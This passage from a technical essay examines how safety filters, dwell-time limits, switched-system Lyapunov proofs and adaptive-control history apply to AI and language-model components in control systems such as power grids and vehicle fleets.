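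At each moment the filter takes the AI's proposed action u_AI and solves this problem:

minimise |u − u_AI|² over all permitted u that satisfy the inequality

If the proposed action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest action that satisfies it. The inequality is linear in u, so with ordinary actuator limits a computer can find this action many times a second.

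Take the frequency equation alone, x′ = −x + u, where the AI now chooses the supply surplus u directly and the frequency deviation x must stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the inequality becomes

2x² − 2xu ≥ −(1 − x²)

At x = 0.1 the AI may choose any surplus up to about 5. At x = 0.8 the limit is 1.025, so if the AI proposes 2, the filter applies 1.025. At x = 1 the limit is exactly 1, and the damping cancels a surplus of that size, so the frequency rises no further.

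Most of the design work lies in ensuring that at least one permitted action keeps the system safe. If the plant were x′ = x + u with u between −0.5 and 0.5, no action could bring the state back from beyond 0.5. The designer would have to shrink the safe set to deviations of at most 0.5, even if the equipment tolerates deviations of 1. Another difficulty arises when the action affects safety only indirectly. Braking changes a car's speed at once but its distance from the next car only later, so u does not appear in h′. Designers then define ψ = h′ + αh and apply the filter to ψ, with the condition ψ′ ≥ −αψ. If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, which keeps h from falling below zero.

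### Language models as slow supervisors

Language models are too slow and too irregular for this kind of fast loop. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey attempts to combine them with networked control systems. They recommend using the model as a supervisor that sets parameters, such as a target, a limit or a controller's settings, every few seconds or minutes. A certified controller then acts on these parameters within milliseconds, behind a safety filter.

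In Du and Chan's mathematical version, the model returns a list of parameters θ at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and the fast controller uses the latest list until a new one arrives. This turns several weaknesses of language models into problems that control engineers have studied for decades. The model's response time becomes a delay. A failed or timed-out call becomes a lost packet, after which the controller keeps the old values. Numbers written as text have limited precision, as in any digital channel. However, the controller accepts a wrong but plausible answer as if it were correct. Du and Chan model such an answer as a bounded disturbance.

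They sort existing systems into three categories by what the language model does and which guarantee survives.

In design-time use, the language model works offline, and conventional tools verify its output before anyone installs it. LLM4PLC, for example, generates programs for industrial controllers and checks them formally. Classical guarantees then apply in full because the model is not part of the running system.

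In supervisory use, the model changes θ during operation while a certified controller acts on the plant. For example, the driving system LanguageMPC uses a language model's decisions to adjust the parameters of a predictive controller. The survey lists inner-loop stability as the guarantee that still holds.

In systems dominated by the language model, the model plans or outputs the actions itself. RT-2, for example, turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. Such systems have only weak or purely empirical guarantees, and their safety depends on an external monitor that can veto an action.

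The guarantee in the supervisory category holds only if the inner loop is stable for every parameter the model may choose, not only for the intended one. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u, the controller applies u = −θx and the intended θ is 3, which gives x′ = −2x. If the model returns 0.5 instead, then x′ = 0.5x and the state grows without limit. The error in θ is only 2.5, but it changes the action by 2.5x, so the disturbance grows with the state and is not bounded. Restricting θ to values between 2 and 4 keeps this loop stable. In systems with several state variables, a designer may also have to limit how often the supervisor changes modes.

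Language models that coordinate many agents may also adjust how strongly those agents are coupled. In the earlier network of 20 subsystems, raising every coupling from 0.05 to 0.06 lifts the row sum from 0.95 to 1.14, and the Lyapunov proof fails. But if a filter holds each coupling at 0.05 or less, the proof still applies however the language model rearranges the network, because Šiljak's connective stability covers any pattern of links within those bounds. This is probably the clearest case in which confining an AI component allows a classical proof to cover it.

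### What a bound on the errors buys

The stability argument in the survey relies on input-to-state stability. Suppose that the fast loop keeps the deviation x from its target near zero according to

x′ = −2x + e

where e is the control error caused by a wrong parameter. Let the parameter be a demand forecast that is never wrong by more than 0.4, and let the controller's sensitivity be 0.5, meaning that each unit of parameter error changes the control action by at most 0.5. Then e is at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in size. When x is above 0.1, −2x outweighs the largest possible e, so x falls, and the same holds in reverse below −0.1. The state therefore ends within 0.2/2 = 0.1 of its target. From a starting deviation of 1, it is within 0.12 after two units of time.

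Delay and lost calls use up part of the permitted error. Suppose the correct forecast drifts by 0.005 per second, each call takes 20 seconds and a new answer arrives every 60 seconds. Just before an update, the current forecast is based on data that are 80 seconds old, so it may be wrong by 0.4 even if the model made no mistake. If one call fails, the data will be 140 seconds old by the next update, the error can reach 0.7, and the final bound on the state rises from 0.1 to 0.175.

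The bound on wrong answers is the weak point. Suppose that each call independently has a 0.1% chance of an error above 0.4. The chance of at least one breach in 1,000 calls is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At one call per minute, 1,000 calls take less than 17 hours. To keep the chance of a breach over those calls below 1%, the failure rate per call would have to be about one in 100,000. The assumption that calls fail independently is also doubtful, because a misleading document in the model's input may cause errors in many successive calls, and an attacker can look for inputs that cause them.

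Du and Chan call their stability statement "a design template, not a theorem" and identify the missing stability proofs as the field's central open problem. A language model can assign high probabilities to words that are wrong, so engineers cannot infer its error rate from those probabilities. One candidate remedy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a threshold that the next error will exceed only with a chosen probability. But the usual versions assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and a controller's own actions can make that assumption false. The survey finds that no current method provides the uniform bound that the proof needs.

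Confining the forecasts can give a cruder bound without statistics. If the fast controller accepts only forecasts in a range of length 2, and the correct value also lies in that range, the forecast error cannot exceed 2. The control error is then at most 1, and the state always ends within 0.5 of its target. An engineer could size the equipment for 0.5 and treat 0.1 as normal performance. The proof depends on the fast loop and the range check, which is a few lines of code.

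### Safe without settling

The most direct objection is that a filter can keep a system safe without making it settle. In the Simplex example, suppose the module returns control to the AI whenever the distance has shrunk to 0.5. An AI that always pushes the state away from the equilibrium will then lose control to the module, regain it and push again, so the frequency stays within its limit but never settles.

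A filter can also create new resting points. Suppose a robot heads straight for a target behind a long flat wall. The filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the wall, and the rest carries it to the point on the wall nearest the target. There the proposed velocity points directly at the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these undesired equilibria, along with limit cycles (repeating oscillations) and trajectories that grow without bound. All three can occur even when the original controller is stable.

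For simple systems there is a partial reply. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) analyses stability, boundedness and unwanted equilibria for a linear plant with one affine limit, such as a cap on the flow through a line. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) reports that simple conditions are now known to guarantee exponential convergence from every starting state in this setting. It also examines how much model error the filtered system can tolerate before it loses stability, since most earlier work measured only how robust the system's safety was.

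These results help less with an AI controller than they seem to, because Mousavi and colleagues assume that the original controller already stabilises the plant with the desired margin, so only the filter's interventions need analysis. If nobody has proved this for the AI, it may make the system oscillate well inside the limits, where the filter will let every action through.

The designer can instead build convergence into the filter by requiring a Lyapunov function to fall. For the frequency equation x′ = −x + u with V = x², the condition V′ ≤ −V limits the surplus u to at most x/2 when x is positive. At x = 0.8 the AI may choose at most 0.4, compared with 1.025 under the safety filter, and at x = 0.1 at most 0.05, compared with about 5. The state now converges whatever the AI proposes, but the AI has almost no choices left near the equilibrium. Mestres and colleagues note that an earlier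 attempt to combine the safety and convergence conditions in one filter introduced a different set of unwanted equilibria and came with a proof of only local convergence.

### The filter's own model

A filter also needs a model, because f and g appear in its inequality, but the model has to describe the plant, not the AI. Engineers usually know far more about turbines and batteries than about a trained network, and they can allow for errors in the model. If the frequency equation may be wrong by up to 0.2, the filter's limit at x = 0.8 falls from 1.025 to 0.825, and the safety proof still holds.

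That reply is weaker in a system of systems, where the plant that one company's filter acts on includes other companies' software. To treat that software as model error, the company needs a bound on the software's effects or, as Schoellig and colleagues also allow, a probability distribution, and a neighbour may provide neither. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) tries to replace missing equations with data, in a network where each subsystem receives its neighbours' states as inputs. However, such data go out of date when an owner changes its software.

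The filter also needs a trustworthy measurement of the state. If it uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the next car from camera images, the AI is no longer fully confined. If the network estimates 50 metres when the true distance is 20, the filter will treat a dangerous action as safe.

### Filters with different owners

The hardest objection for a system of systems is that filters run by different owners may conflict. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents move along a line, and a formation rule pushes them towards a separation of 1.4. The first agent starts at −0.3 and the second at 0.3. The second must not go beyond 0.5, but it has no control input of its own. The rule initially pushes it outwards at a speed of 2, so only the first agent can keep it within its limit, by moving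 to −0.9 or farther before the second reaches 0.5. If the first agent also had to stay within 0.5 of the origin, it could not move that far.

The same thing can happen on a grid. Suppose a falling frequency requires two companies to supply at least 1 unit of extra power between them. A battery owner can supply at most 0.6, and a solar firm's filter caps its output at 0.3 to protect a local line. Each company can obey its own limits, but together they can supply only 0.9.

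*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) provides an exact test for such conflicts. For every weighting of the safety limits, it subtracts what the limits require from the most the actuators can supply. The smallest surplus is the feasibility reserve, and a joint solution exists exactly when the reserve is zero or more. In the grid example, the reserve is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The test also identifies which interaction causes a conflict. In 52 simulated conflicts, relaxing the limit it identified restored a solution in 94% of cases, while simple rules such as relaxing the limit between the two closest vehicles worked in only 4% to 6%.

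Separate filters may not find a joint solution even when one exists. If the battery could supply 0.8 and the solar firm only 0.3, together they could supply 1.1. An equal split would fail because it assigns 0.5 to the solar firm, but assigning 0.75 to the battery and 0.25 to the solar firm would work. Sah and Keshavan calculate the best split at each moment and send it to the individual filters. Some joint solutions, however, cannot be split into shares of zero or more. If the solar firm had to draw 0.2 from the grid for its own safety while the battery could supply 1.5, the total would be enough, but the solar firm could not meet even a share of zero.

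In simulated fleets of 6 to 12, vehicles crossed one another's paths and could accelerate only in the direction they faced. With unequal vehicles and an equal split among them, at least one filter had no solution in about half of all control steps, and 118 of 160 runs violated a safety limit. The calculated split reduced these figures to 6.2% of steps and 24 runs. A single filter for the whole fleet still had no solution in 5.6% of steps, so the split probably does not cause most of the remaining failures. The test applies to one instant and does not show that a solution will exist a moment later. It also needs the joint state and every vehicle's limits, which competing companies may refuse to share.

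*Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest result on whole trajectories. Its filter plans several steps ahead and permits temporary violations but penalises them. Each agent has a function that measures how far it is outside its safe set, and the sum of these functions must fall, though individual ones may rise. For example, one car's violation may drop from 0.3 to 0.15 while its neighbour's rises from 0 to 0.1, because the total falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that the filter's planning problem always has a solution and that the whole network returns to safety from any starting state in a known region.

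This approach requires the agents to follow a common protocol, exchange information with their neighbours and accept brief violations for one another's benefit. The main theorem also assumes a perfect model. In a simulation with 40 cars, the first two behind the leader started in contact with the car ahead and every controller commanded twice the maximum acceleration, yet the filter restored safe spacing. A test with four miniature race cars also recovered after cars joined the line at high speed. However, that test used central solvers, and Ohnemus and colleagues switched off the check on whether a new car may join.

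Other recent work does not resolve the conflict between owners. Butler and colleagues let agents give more weight to a neighbour that is closer to its limit, and show that this can enlarge the neighbour's set of safe actions. But their safety guarantee assumes that each agent's local problem always has a solution. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) makes a similar assumption for every state. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) examines several limits on one system, which is a different problem from several owners who each have their own limit. None of these studies proves that independently designed filters will always have a joint solution without a common protocol and temporary violations.

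Owners can avoid the problem if each has enough control to hold its own limit whatever its neighbours do within theirs. No filter then depends on another, and the safe region is a box like the one in the vector Lyapunov proofs. In the two-agent example, suppose both agents have their own controls and must stay within 0.5 of the origin. When the second agent is at 0.5, the formation rule pushes it outwards with a strength of 1 if the first agent is at −0.5, but 3.5 if the first agent is also at 0.5. The second agent therefore needs an actuator of strength 3.5 to hold its limit on its own, compared with 1 if it can rely on the first agent to keep its distance.

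## Whether a proof survives components that change while running

A safety filter can keep a system within its limits even if the program whose commands it checks changes every minute. A proof that the system settles is less robust to such changes, because replacing one controller with another can push the system away from its equilibrium even if engineers have certified both as stable.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

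Suppose a program switches between two controllers for the same plant, which then follows one of two sets of equations:

Controller 1: x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂
Controller 2: x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂

Either controller alone makes the plant asymptotically stable. The state circles the origin about five times per unit of time, on a roughly elliptical path that shrinks as e^(−t). The ellipse is tall under controller 1 and wide under controller 2.

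Now suppose the program uses controller 2 whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and controller 1 whenever their signs differ. From (0, 1), controller 2 carries the state along a wide ellipse to about (3, 0). Controller 1 then carries it along a tall ellipse to about (0, −9). The distance from the origin triples with every quarter-turn, so it grows about 80-fold over a full turn, which takes 0.2 units of time. *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a TalTech lecture, presents this pair under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable".

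If the program swaps the roles of the two controllers, the distance instead falls to about 0.3 of its previous value with every quarter-turn. The program switches equally often in both cases, so the outcome depends on where the state is at each switch. Testing each controller separately, even for a month, would reveal nothing wrong with either.

If one Lyapunov function decreased under both controllers, it would keep decreasing however the program switched between them. One switching rule makes the state diverge, so no such function exists for this pair. Each controller still has its own Lyapunov function, and engineers can build a proof from the two.

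### Switching slowly enough on average

For controller 1, take V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂². Its rate of change is

V₁′ = 20x₁(−x₁ + 10x₂) + 2x₂(−100x₁ − x₂) = −20x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V₁

Similarly, V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² falls at a relative rate of 2 under controller 2. At each switch, the proof changes from one function to the other. Neither function is ever more than ten times the other, so the value of the function in use grows by a factor of at most 10 at each switch. After k switches in time T, that value is at most 10ᵏe^(−2T) times its initial value.

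The proof therefore needs a limit on k. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, supplied one in 1999. Dwell time is the time a system stays in one mode (here, under one controller) before it switches to another. A system has an average dwell time of τ if the number of switches in any interval of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τ

The constant N₀ allows for occasional bursts. Substituting this limit for k gives a bound of 10^(N₀) e^(−(2 − ln 10/τ)T), which goes to zero if

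τ > ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15

The requirement is almost exact for this pair of controllers. If the program switches every 1.142 time units, always at the worst point in the cycle, the distance still grows by about 0.9% per switch.

Bursts of switching do not affect convergence, but they can still cause damage. Three switches in quick succession can multiply the distance from equilibrium by 27 before the decay takes over. On a power grid, protective relays would probably have disconnected the generators by then. Requiring an average wait between switches is also a weaker condition than requiring a minimum wait before every switch. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, published in 2025, gives a counterexample in which a wait long enough to guarantee stability as a minimum is too short as an average.

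Stability can also be tested without timing the switches. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives each mode its own Lyapunov function. The system is stable if, whenever it returns to a mode, that mode's function is lower than when the system last left it. The unstable switching rule fails this test at once, because the state leaves controller 2 near (3, 0), where V₂ is about 9, and returns to it near (0, −9), where V₂ is about 820. A small supervisory program that knows the state could refuse such a switch, regardless of why the AI requested it. The test guarantees that the state stays near the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it.

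### Why a compulsory wait can be dangerous

Hespanha and Morse point out that a timer that keeps every controller in place for a minimum time may fail to protect a nonlinear plant, because the state can escape to infinity during the wait. If the minimum is 1.15 units of time and a badly chosen controller produces x′ = x², for example, a state that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit, before the timer allows a switch.

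They analyse a supervisor that can switch sooner when necessary. It has m candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the plant. It keeps a running score of every model's prediction errors, in which old errors fade at a rate of 2λ. It changes controllers only when the current score is at least 1 + h times the best one. This margin, called hysteresis, stops the supervisor from switching back and forth over small differences. In the long run, the average dwell time is at least

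ln(1 + h)/(2λm)

With λ = 0.1, an average of 1.15 requires the current model's score to be about 1.6 times the best score when there are two candidates, and ten times the best score when there are ten. A large set of controllers therefore makes the supervisor slower to correct a bad choice, unless the designer finds a tighter bound.

Earlier proofs for such supervisors relied on switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. Hespanha and Morse allow switching to continue forever, but they assume that one of the candidate models matches the real plant. An AI program that writes its own controllers may not offer a suitable candidate.

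### Adaptation uses up the margin

In March 2026 the engineers Eslami and Yu extended this mathematics to AI agents that modify a control system while it runs. They define agency as the authority to make such changes and divide it into five levels.

| Level | What the agent may change | Condition for stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the control law is fixed | The ordinary proof |
| 2 | The controller's parameters | Lρ < γ |
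| 3 | Which controller or strategy is in use | τ > ln ν/(γ − Lρ) |
| 4 | How the modules of the control system are connected | τ_c > ln ν_c/γ |
| 5 | The design and objectives of the control system | All the costs together must be below γ |

Here γ is the rate at which V falls while the parameters are frozen, ρ is the greatest speed at which they may change, and L measures how sensitive V is to them. V may rise by a factor of at most ν at each change of controller. The equivalents of τ and ν for changes to the connections between modules are τ_c and ν_c.

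Their Theorem 1 combines the second and third levels. While the agent adjusts parameters, V falls at a rate of at least γ − Lρ instead of γ, because part of the decay only makes up for the adjustments. V then needs more time to recover from each switch. In the two-controller example, γ is 2 and ν is 10. If adaptation costs 1 unit of decay, the required average dwell time rises from 1.15 to

ln(10)/(2 − 1) ≈ 2.30

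Delay also reduces the decay rate, because an agent that has to consult a database or run a long calculation acts on older measurements.

Eslami and Yu add the costs together into what they call a stability budget:

γ > adaptation + changes of design + delay + ln ν/τ + ln ν_c/τ_c

Suppose the plant provides 2 units of decay, of which adaptation uses 0.5, changes of objective 0.2 and delay 0.3. This leaves 1 unit for switching, so the average dwell time must again exceed 2.30. If the agent then learns twice as fast, only 0.5 remains for switching, and the required dwell time rises to 4.6.

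On a grid, different companies may control these terms. A charging company could double its program's learning rate while the network operator's program was switching every three units of time. The proof would then no longer cover the operator's program, even though the operator had changed nothing. Eslami and Yu recognise that no single agent can generally verify or enforce the budget, and suggest either a shared budget or a supervisor, but their theorems cover one agent in one loop.

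The limit on switching also applies to all owners combined. If a single Lyapunov function V describes the whole grid and any company's switch can raise it tenfold, twenty companies must share an average of one switch per 1.15 units of time, so each can switch only once every 23 units on average. Separate Lyapunov functions would relax this limit, because one company's switch would directly raise only its own function, but the proof would then need bounds on the coupling between the companies' systems.

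Eslami and Yu also use hysteresis to enforce a dwell time. The agent computes a decision score and selects one controller when the score reaches h and the other when it reaches −h. If the score changes at a rate of at most M, moving from one threshold to the other takes at least 2h/M. With h = 0.3 and M = 0.5, for example, successive switches are at least 1.2 time units apart. The method needs a limit on how fast the score changes. A language model has no natural limit, so a safety filter would have to impose one.

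### Errors in the general theorem

Theorem 2, which is meant to justify the full budget, has contradictory assumptions. It requires its Lyapunov function V to be at least a fixed multiple of |χ|², where χ contains every continuous variable, including the adapted parameters θ and the design variables d. It also requires V to fall at a rate of at least γV while θ and d are frozen. If θ is frozen at 3, the first condition keeps V from dropping below some positive number, but the second would make it decay to zero. Both can hold only if θ and d are zero.

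A simple adaptive controller shows why the conditions clash. Take the plant x′ = −x + 2u with the controller u = −kx, and let the gain k grow according to k′ = x². This is a Level 2 agent with one parameter. Engineers usually prove such a controller stable with a function that includes the parameter:

V = x²/2 + k²
V′ = −x² − 2kx² + 2kx² = −x²

V never rises, and x converges to zero. But from x = 1 and k = 0, the gain settles at about 0.37 and V at about 0.13. V cannot fall at a rate proportional to itself, because V stops falling when x is zero.

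Theorem 1 avoids the contradiction because it requires V to be comparable only to |x|², so V is zero whenever the plant is at equilibrium, whatever the parameters are. The theorem concludes that x converges and θ stays bounded, but the boundedness of θ is already one of its assumptions. In the example, V = x² satisfies the theorem's conditions because V falls at a rate of at least 2 for every k ≥ 0.

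Much of Theorem 2 would hold with the same change. If V measured only the plant, and θ and d stayed within known bounds, the budget would still imply that the plant converges. V would also have to exclude the agent's memory, because Theorem 2 requires that memory to converge to zero, and an agent's record of past messages usually grows. Even then, every permitted setting must have the same equilibrium, so a proof of convergence would apply only between changes of target. The theorem also assumes that the destabilizing effect of delay is proportional to the present value of V, although a delayed signal depends on earlier states, which may have been much larger. Eslami and Yu's separate result on delay correctly accounts for this by using a function of the recent history.

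### Recomputing the simulations

In one version of the paper, Eslami and Yu asked gemma3:1b, a small open language model from Google, for a rule for switching between a controller that regulates the state and one that tracks a target output. The resulting rule uses the regulator when x₁ is above 0.55 and the tracker otherwise. They report rapid switching near this threshold and an unstable trajectory, even though each controller is stable on its own.

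The printed equations do not behave this way. The paper lists eigenvalues of −1.016 and −1.017 for the regulator, but the printed matrix has eigenvalues of about −1.02 ± 0.93i. It lists −1.019 and −0.331 for the tracker, but the printed matrix has about −0.67 ± 0.88i. Both controllers are stable with either set of eigenvalues, so this error alone would not matter much.

The trajectory is a more serious problem. From the printed starting state, (2, −1.2), x₁ falls to the threshold of 0.55 after about 0.18 units of time, when x₂ is about −1.87. Both controllers push x₁ further down at that point, so the state crosses the threshold without rapid switching. Under the tracker, x₁ then drops to about −1.7, rises to about 0.15 and decays to zero. It never returns to the threshold, so the system switches only once.

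Rapid switching is possible in these equations only if the state reaches the threshold with x₂ between about 0.55 and 0.60, and even then the switching would end within about 0.15 units of time. The simulation may have used different equations from the printed ones, since a tracker that holds the output at 1 needs a constant term in its control law and the printed law has none.

Another simulation in the same version switches between two ways of connecting the control system. The state grows much more when each arrangement stays active for eight steps than when it stays active for one. This suggests that one arrangement is unstable by itself, in which case a longer dwell time lets the state grow more. The average dwell-time theorem applies only if every arrangement is stable by itself.

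If an agent can install a faulty controller, the proof must also limit the share of time that the faulty controller runs. Suppose V decays exponentially at a rate of 2 under good controllers and grows at a rate of 3 under bad ones. Suppose also that V jumps tenfold at each switch, and that switches are five time units apart on average. The jumps then add about 0.46 to the average growth rate, so bad controllers can run for at most about 31% of the time. The proof therefore depends on how quickly someone detects and removes a bad controller.

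A different version of the paper has a better example. It predicts stability for average dwell times above 1.30 seconds and reports instability in simulation below about 1.2 seconds. If the two printed modes alternate without delay, the boundary is about 1.27 seconds, so switching too fast does destabilise this system. But the theorem cannot give the 1.30-second figure. In one mode, some states shrink only as e^(−0.10t), so γ can be at most about 0.20. Alternating every second also makes the state grow by about 53% every two seconds, so ν must be large enough that the theorem requires a dwell time of at least 3.1 seconds. The agreement between 1.30 and 1.2 is therefore not evidence that the theorem predicts the boundary accurately.

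These mistakes do not affect Theorem 1 or the two-controller example. The full budget is still a reasonable design rule, but it needs a corrected proof.

### A crash and a counterexample

Adaptive controllers flew long before neural networks did, and their record shows what can go wrong when a controller changes itself. On 15 November 1967, the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up during its descent. The aircraft had completed 64 earlier flights. Its adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, raised its own gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered the gain if the oscillation grew. This let it work at very different speeds and altitudes without a detailed model of the aircraft.

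On the last flight, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system and added to the pilot's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin, but the MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation in pitch. As the aircraft dived into thicker air, its control surfaces became more powerful, but the controller did not reduce its gain enough, and the forces exceeded what the structure could bear.

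According to NASA's accounts of the inquiry, the pilot lost control mainly because of distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance contributing, and the adaptive controller then caused the breakup. The crash is therefore fair evidence that adaptation can fail in conditions its designers did not expect. It is little evidence about Lyapunov proofs, because the MH-96 did not have one. In 2010 Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the flight in simulation and argued that an adaptive controller designed with Lyapunov methods would have performed better.

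By 1980 several groups had proved that adaptive controllers were stable if the plant met certain conditions, including a known limit on the order of its equations. The more direct challenge to these proofs came in 1982, when Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein presented work showing that these controllers could become unstable if the plant had small, fast dynamics that the model omitted. They published a full version in 1985.

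In their best-known example, the designer's model is x′ = −x + 2u, the same plant as above. Under the control law u = −kx, the model becomes x′ = −(1 + 2k)x, so a larger gain k only makes it settle faster. In the real plant, the control signal first passes through another component that responds about fifteen times as fast as the model. The designer might reasonably ignore this component, but it delays the correction slightly, which makes the plant unstable once k exceeds about 17.

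The adaptive law can drive the gain past that point by itself. With the simple rule k′ = x², any measurement noise makes the measured x² positive, so k keeps growing even if the plant is at rest. Fast noise with a mean square of 0.01 raises k by about 0.01 per unit of time, so the controller would work well for about 1,700 units before it failed. Rohrs and his colleagues studied more elaborate laws with two gains, in which a persistent disturbance could cause the same kind of slow drift.

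The Lyapunov calculation was correct for the model but failed for the plant, because nothing kept the adaptation within the range where the model was accurate. An AI agent that tunes another company's controller could cause the same failure. It would adjust many more parameters, and the dynamics omitted from the model would be the software of neighbouring systems.

### How engineers repaired the proofs

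Control theorists responded by restricting the adaptation. With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting when the error is too small to distinguish from noise. With projection, it keeps its parameters within a range that the designer has checked, such as gains between 0 and 10 in the example. With leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović developed, the parameters slowly drift back towards a safe value. The example's rule could become

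k′ = x² − 0.01k

The same noise would then hold k near 1 instead of raising it without limit.

Each repair gives up part of the original guarantee. A controller with a dead zone may never remove a small error. Leakage can weaken a controller that is working well. If the plant is x′ = x + 2u, which is unstable without control, k has to stay above 0.5. During a calm period, leakage may lower k below 0.5, and the state then grows until the error pushes k back up. The system stays bounded but has occasional bursts. Projection requires knowing a safe range beforehand, which is a practical problem if the range depends on a neighbour's private software.

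The repaired proofs generally show that the state stays bounded and that its final error is small if the noise and the omitted dynamics are small. They also tend to require slow adaptation or a rule that lowers the learning rate when signals become large. This history gives some support to both sides of the wider dispute. Proofs that ignored part of the plant failed, as critics of Lyapunov analysis might expect, but engineers repaired them within the same theory, mostly by adding explicit bounds, rather than switching to a statistical one.

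### Controllers that learn online

Modern methods follow a similar pattern but learn much richer models. Schoellig and colleagues focus on learning that ends before the controller starts running. Online learning, which continues while the controller runs, is harder to certify.

One solution is to let learning affect performance but not the proof. In learning-based model predictive control, which Anil Aswani and colleagues described in 2013, the controller plans ahead with two models. It uses a learned model, updated during operation, to predict which plan will perform best, and a simple fixed model with known error bounds to determine which plans are allowed. If the learned model is badly wrong, the plant may waste energy, but the fixed model still keeps it within its limits. Proving that the plant also settles requires further conditions.

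Another solution uses the learned model in the proof but tracks its uncertainty. In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause started with a controller that had a small certified region of attraction. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect data from states inside the certified region.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state together with a margin of error.
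3. Look for a better controller for which V falls at every next state within that margin.
4. Enlarge the certified region where this succeeds, and repeat.

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, and the controller learned without letting it fall. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and depends on assumptions about how smooth the unknown dynamics are. In a statistical version of Rohrs's objection, Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression can be overconfident if its basis functions (the fixed shapes it combines to fit the data) do not suit the plant.

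A third approach freezes most of the network. Neural-Fly, a drone controller that Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, uses a neural network trained before flight to describe how wind affects a drone. During flight, the controller changes only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs. This makes the online part similar to classical adaptive control, and the researchers could prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a bounded range. They flew the drone in a wind tunnel in winds of up to about 12 metres per second. A company could apply the same idea to a large model by freezing its weights and letting only a few bounded parameters vary.

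*A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) proposes a broader programme called stabilization learning, which makes stability the main goal and optimal performance secondary, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Quan applies the framework to problems as different as drone control and image recognition by treating each as convergence to a set of desired states. The general definition does not limit how fast a policy may change, so a particular method still has to supply that limit.

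### When the neighbours change too

Most of these methods assume that the plant itself stays the same, or changes slowly enough for old data to remain useful. Other companies' software may change faster than that. Consider the system

xₖ₊₁ = θxₖ + uₖ

where θ is an unknown number that depends on the neighbours. The controller estimates it as θ̂ and applies uₖ = −θ̂xₖ, so each step multiplies the deviation by θ − θ̂. The system is certain to converge if the error in θ̂ always stays below a fixed number less than 1.

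If θ and θ̂ both remain between 0.6 and 1.4, the error is at most 0.8. The learner may then change its estimate at every step, for any reason and with no dwell time, because |x| falls in every case. Confining the language model had the same advantage in the previous section, but the advantage disappears when the possible range is wider.

With a wider range, the controller has to learn θ and keep its estimate up to date. Suppose a measurement determines θ to within 0.1, and θ may then drift by 0.02 per step. The error could reach 1 after 45 steps, so the controller needs another good measurement before then. If the neighbours' software changes θ by up to 0.1 per step, the controller has only nine steps. Good measurements are hardest to get when the system is working well, because a state near zero gives almost no information about θ, so the controller may have to disturb the plant slightly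 to get one. If the neighbours are also learning from this controller, how fast they change depends on what it does, and there may no longer be a fixed bound on the drift.

### Measuring how fast agents change

Engineers could settle much of this dispute by measuring how fast deployed agents change. The relevant quantities are already in the theory: how quickly parameters move, how often an agent switches controllers, how far V can jump at a switch, and how old the measurements are when the agent acts. Engineers can often calculate the decay rate γ of the physical plant, and could then check whether it is large enough to offset the measured effects of these changes and delays. Eslami and Yu accept that bounding these effects may be difficult for language models, and leave systematic methods for doing so to future work.

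An operator could easily log every software update, change of mode and change of target, along with the state of the plant at the time, and use these logs to check whether a proposed average dwell time is realistic. The size of an update to a neural network's weights is less informative, because a small change may alter the output sharply and a large one may leave it unchanged. Comparing the actions of the old and new versions on the same recorded states would be better, although it would miss differences at other states.

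A vendor that sends the same update to twenty companies at midnight causes twenty switches almost at once, even if each company updates only once a month. The average dwell time may seem long enough, but N₀ has to be at least about 20, which raises the theoretical bound on V by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Updating one company at a time would reduce N₀ without reducing the number of updates.

Measurements alone can't provide the certain bounds that the theorems assume. Suppose an operator observes 1,000 days without a dangerous burst of changes. If the days are independent, the daily probability could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which means a 67% chance of at least one burst within a year. The operator would need either much more data or a mechanism that enforces a limit by delaying excess changes. That mechanism has to include an exception for emergencies, since keeping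 a bad controller in place may be worse than switching again.

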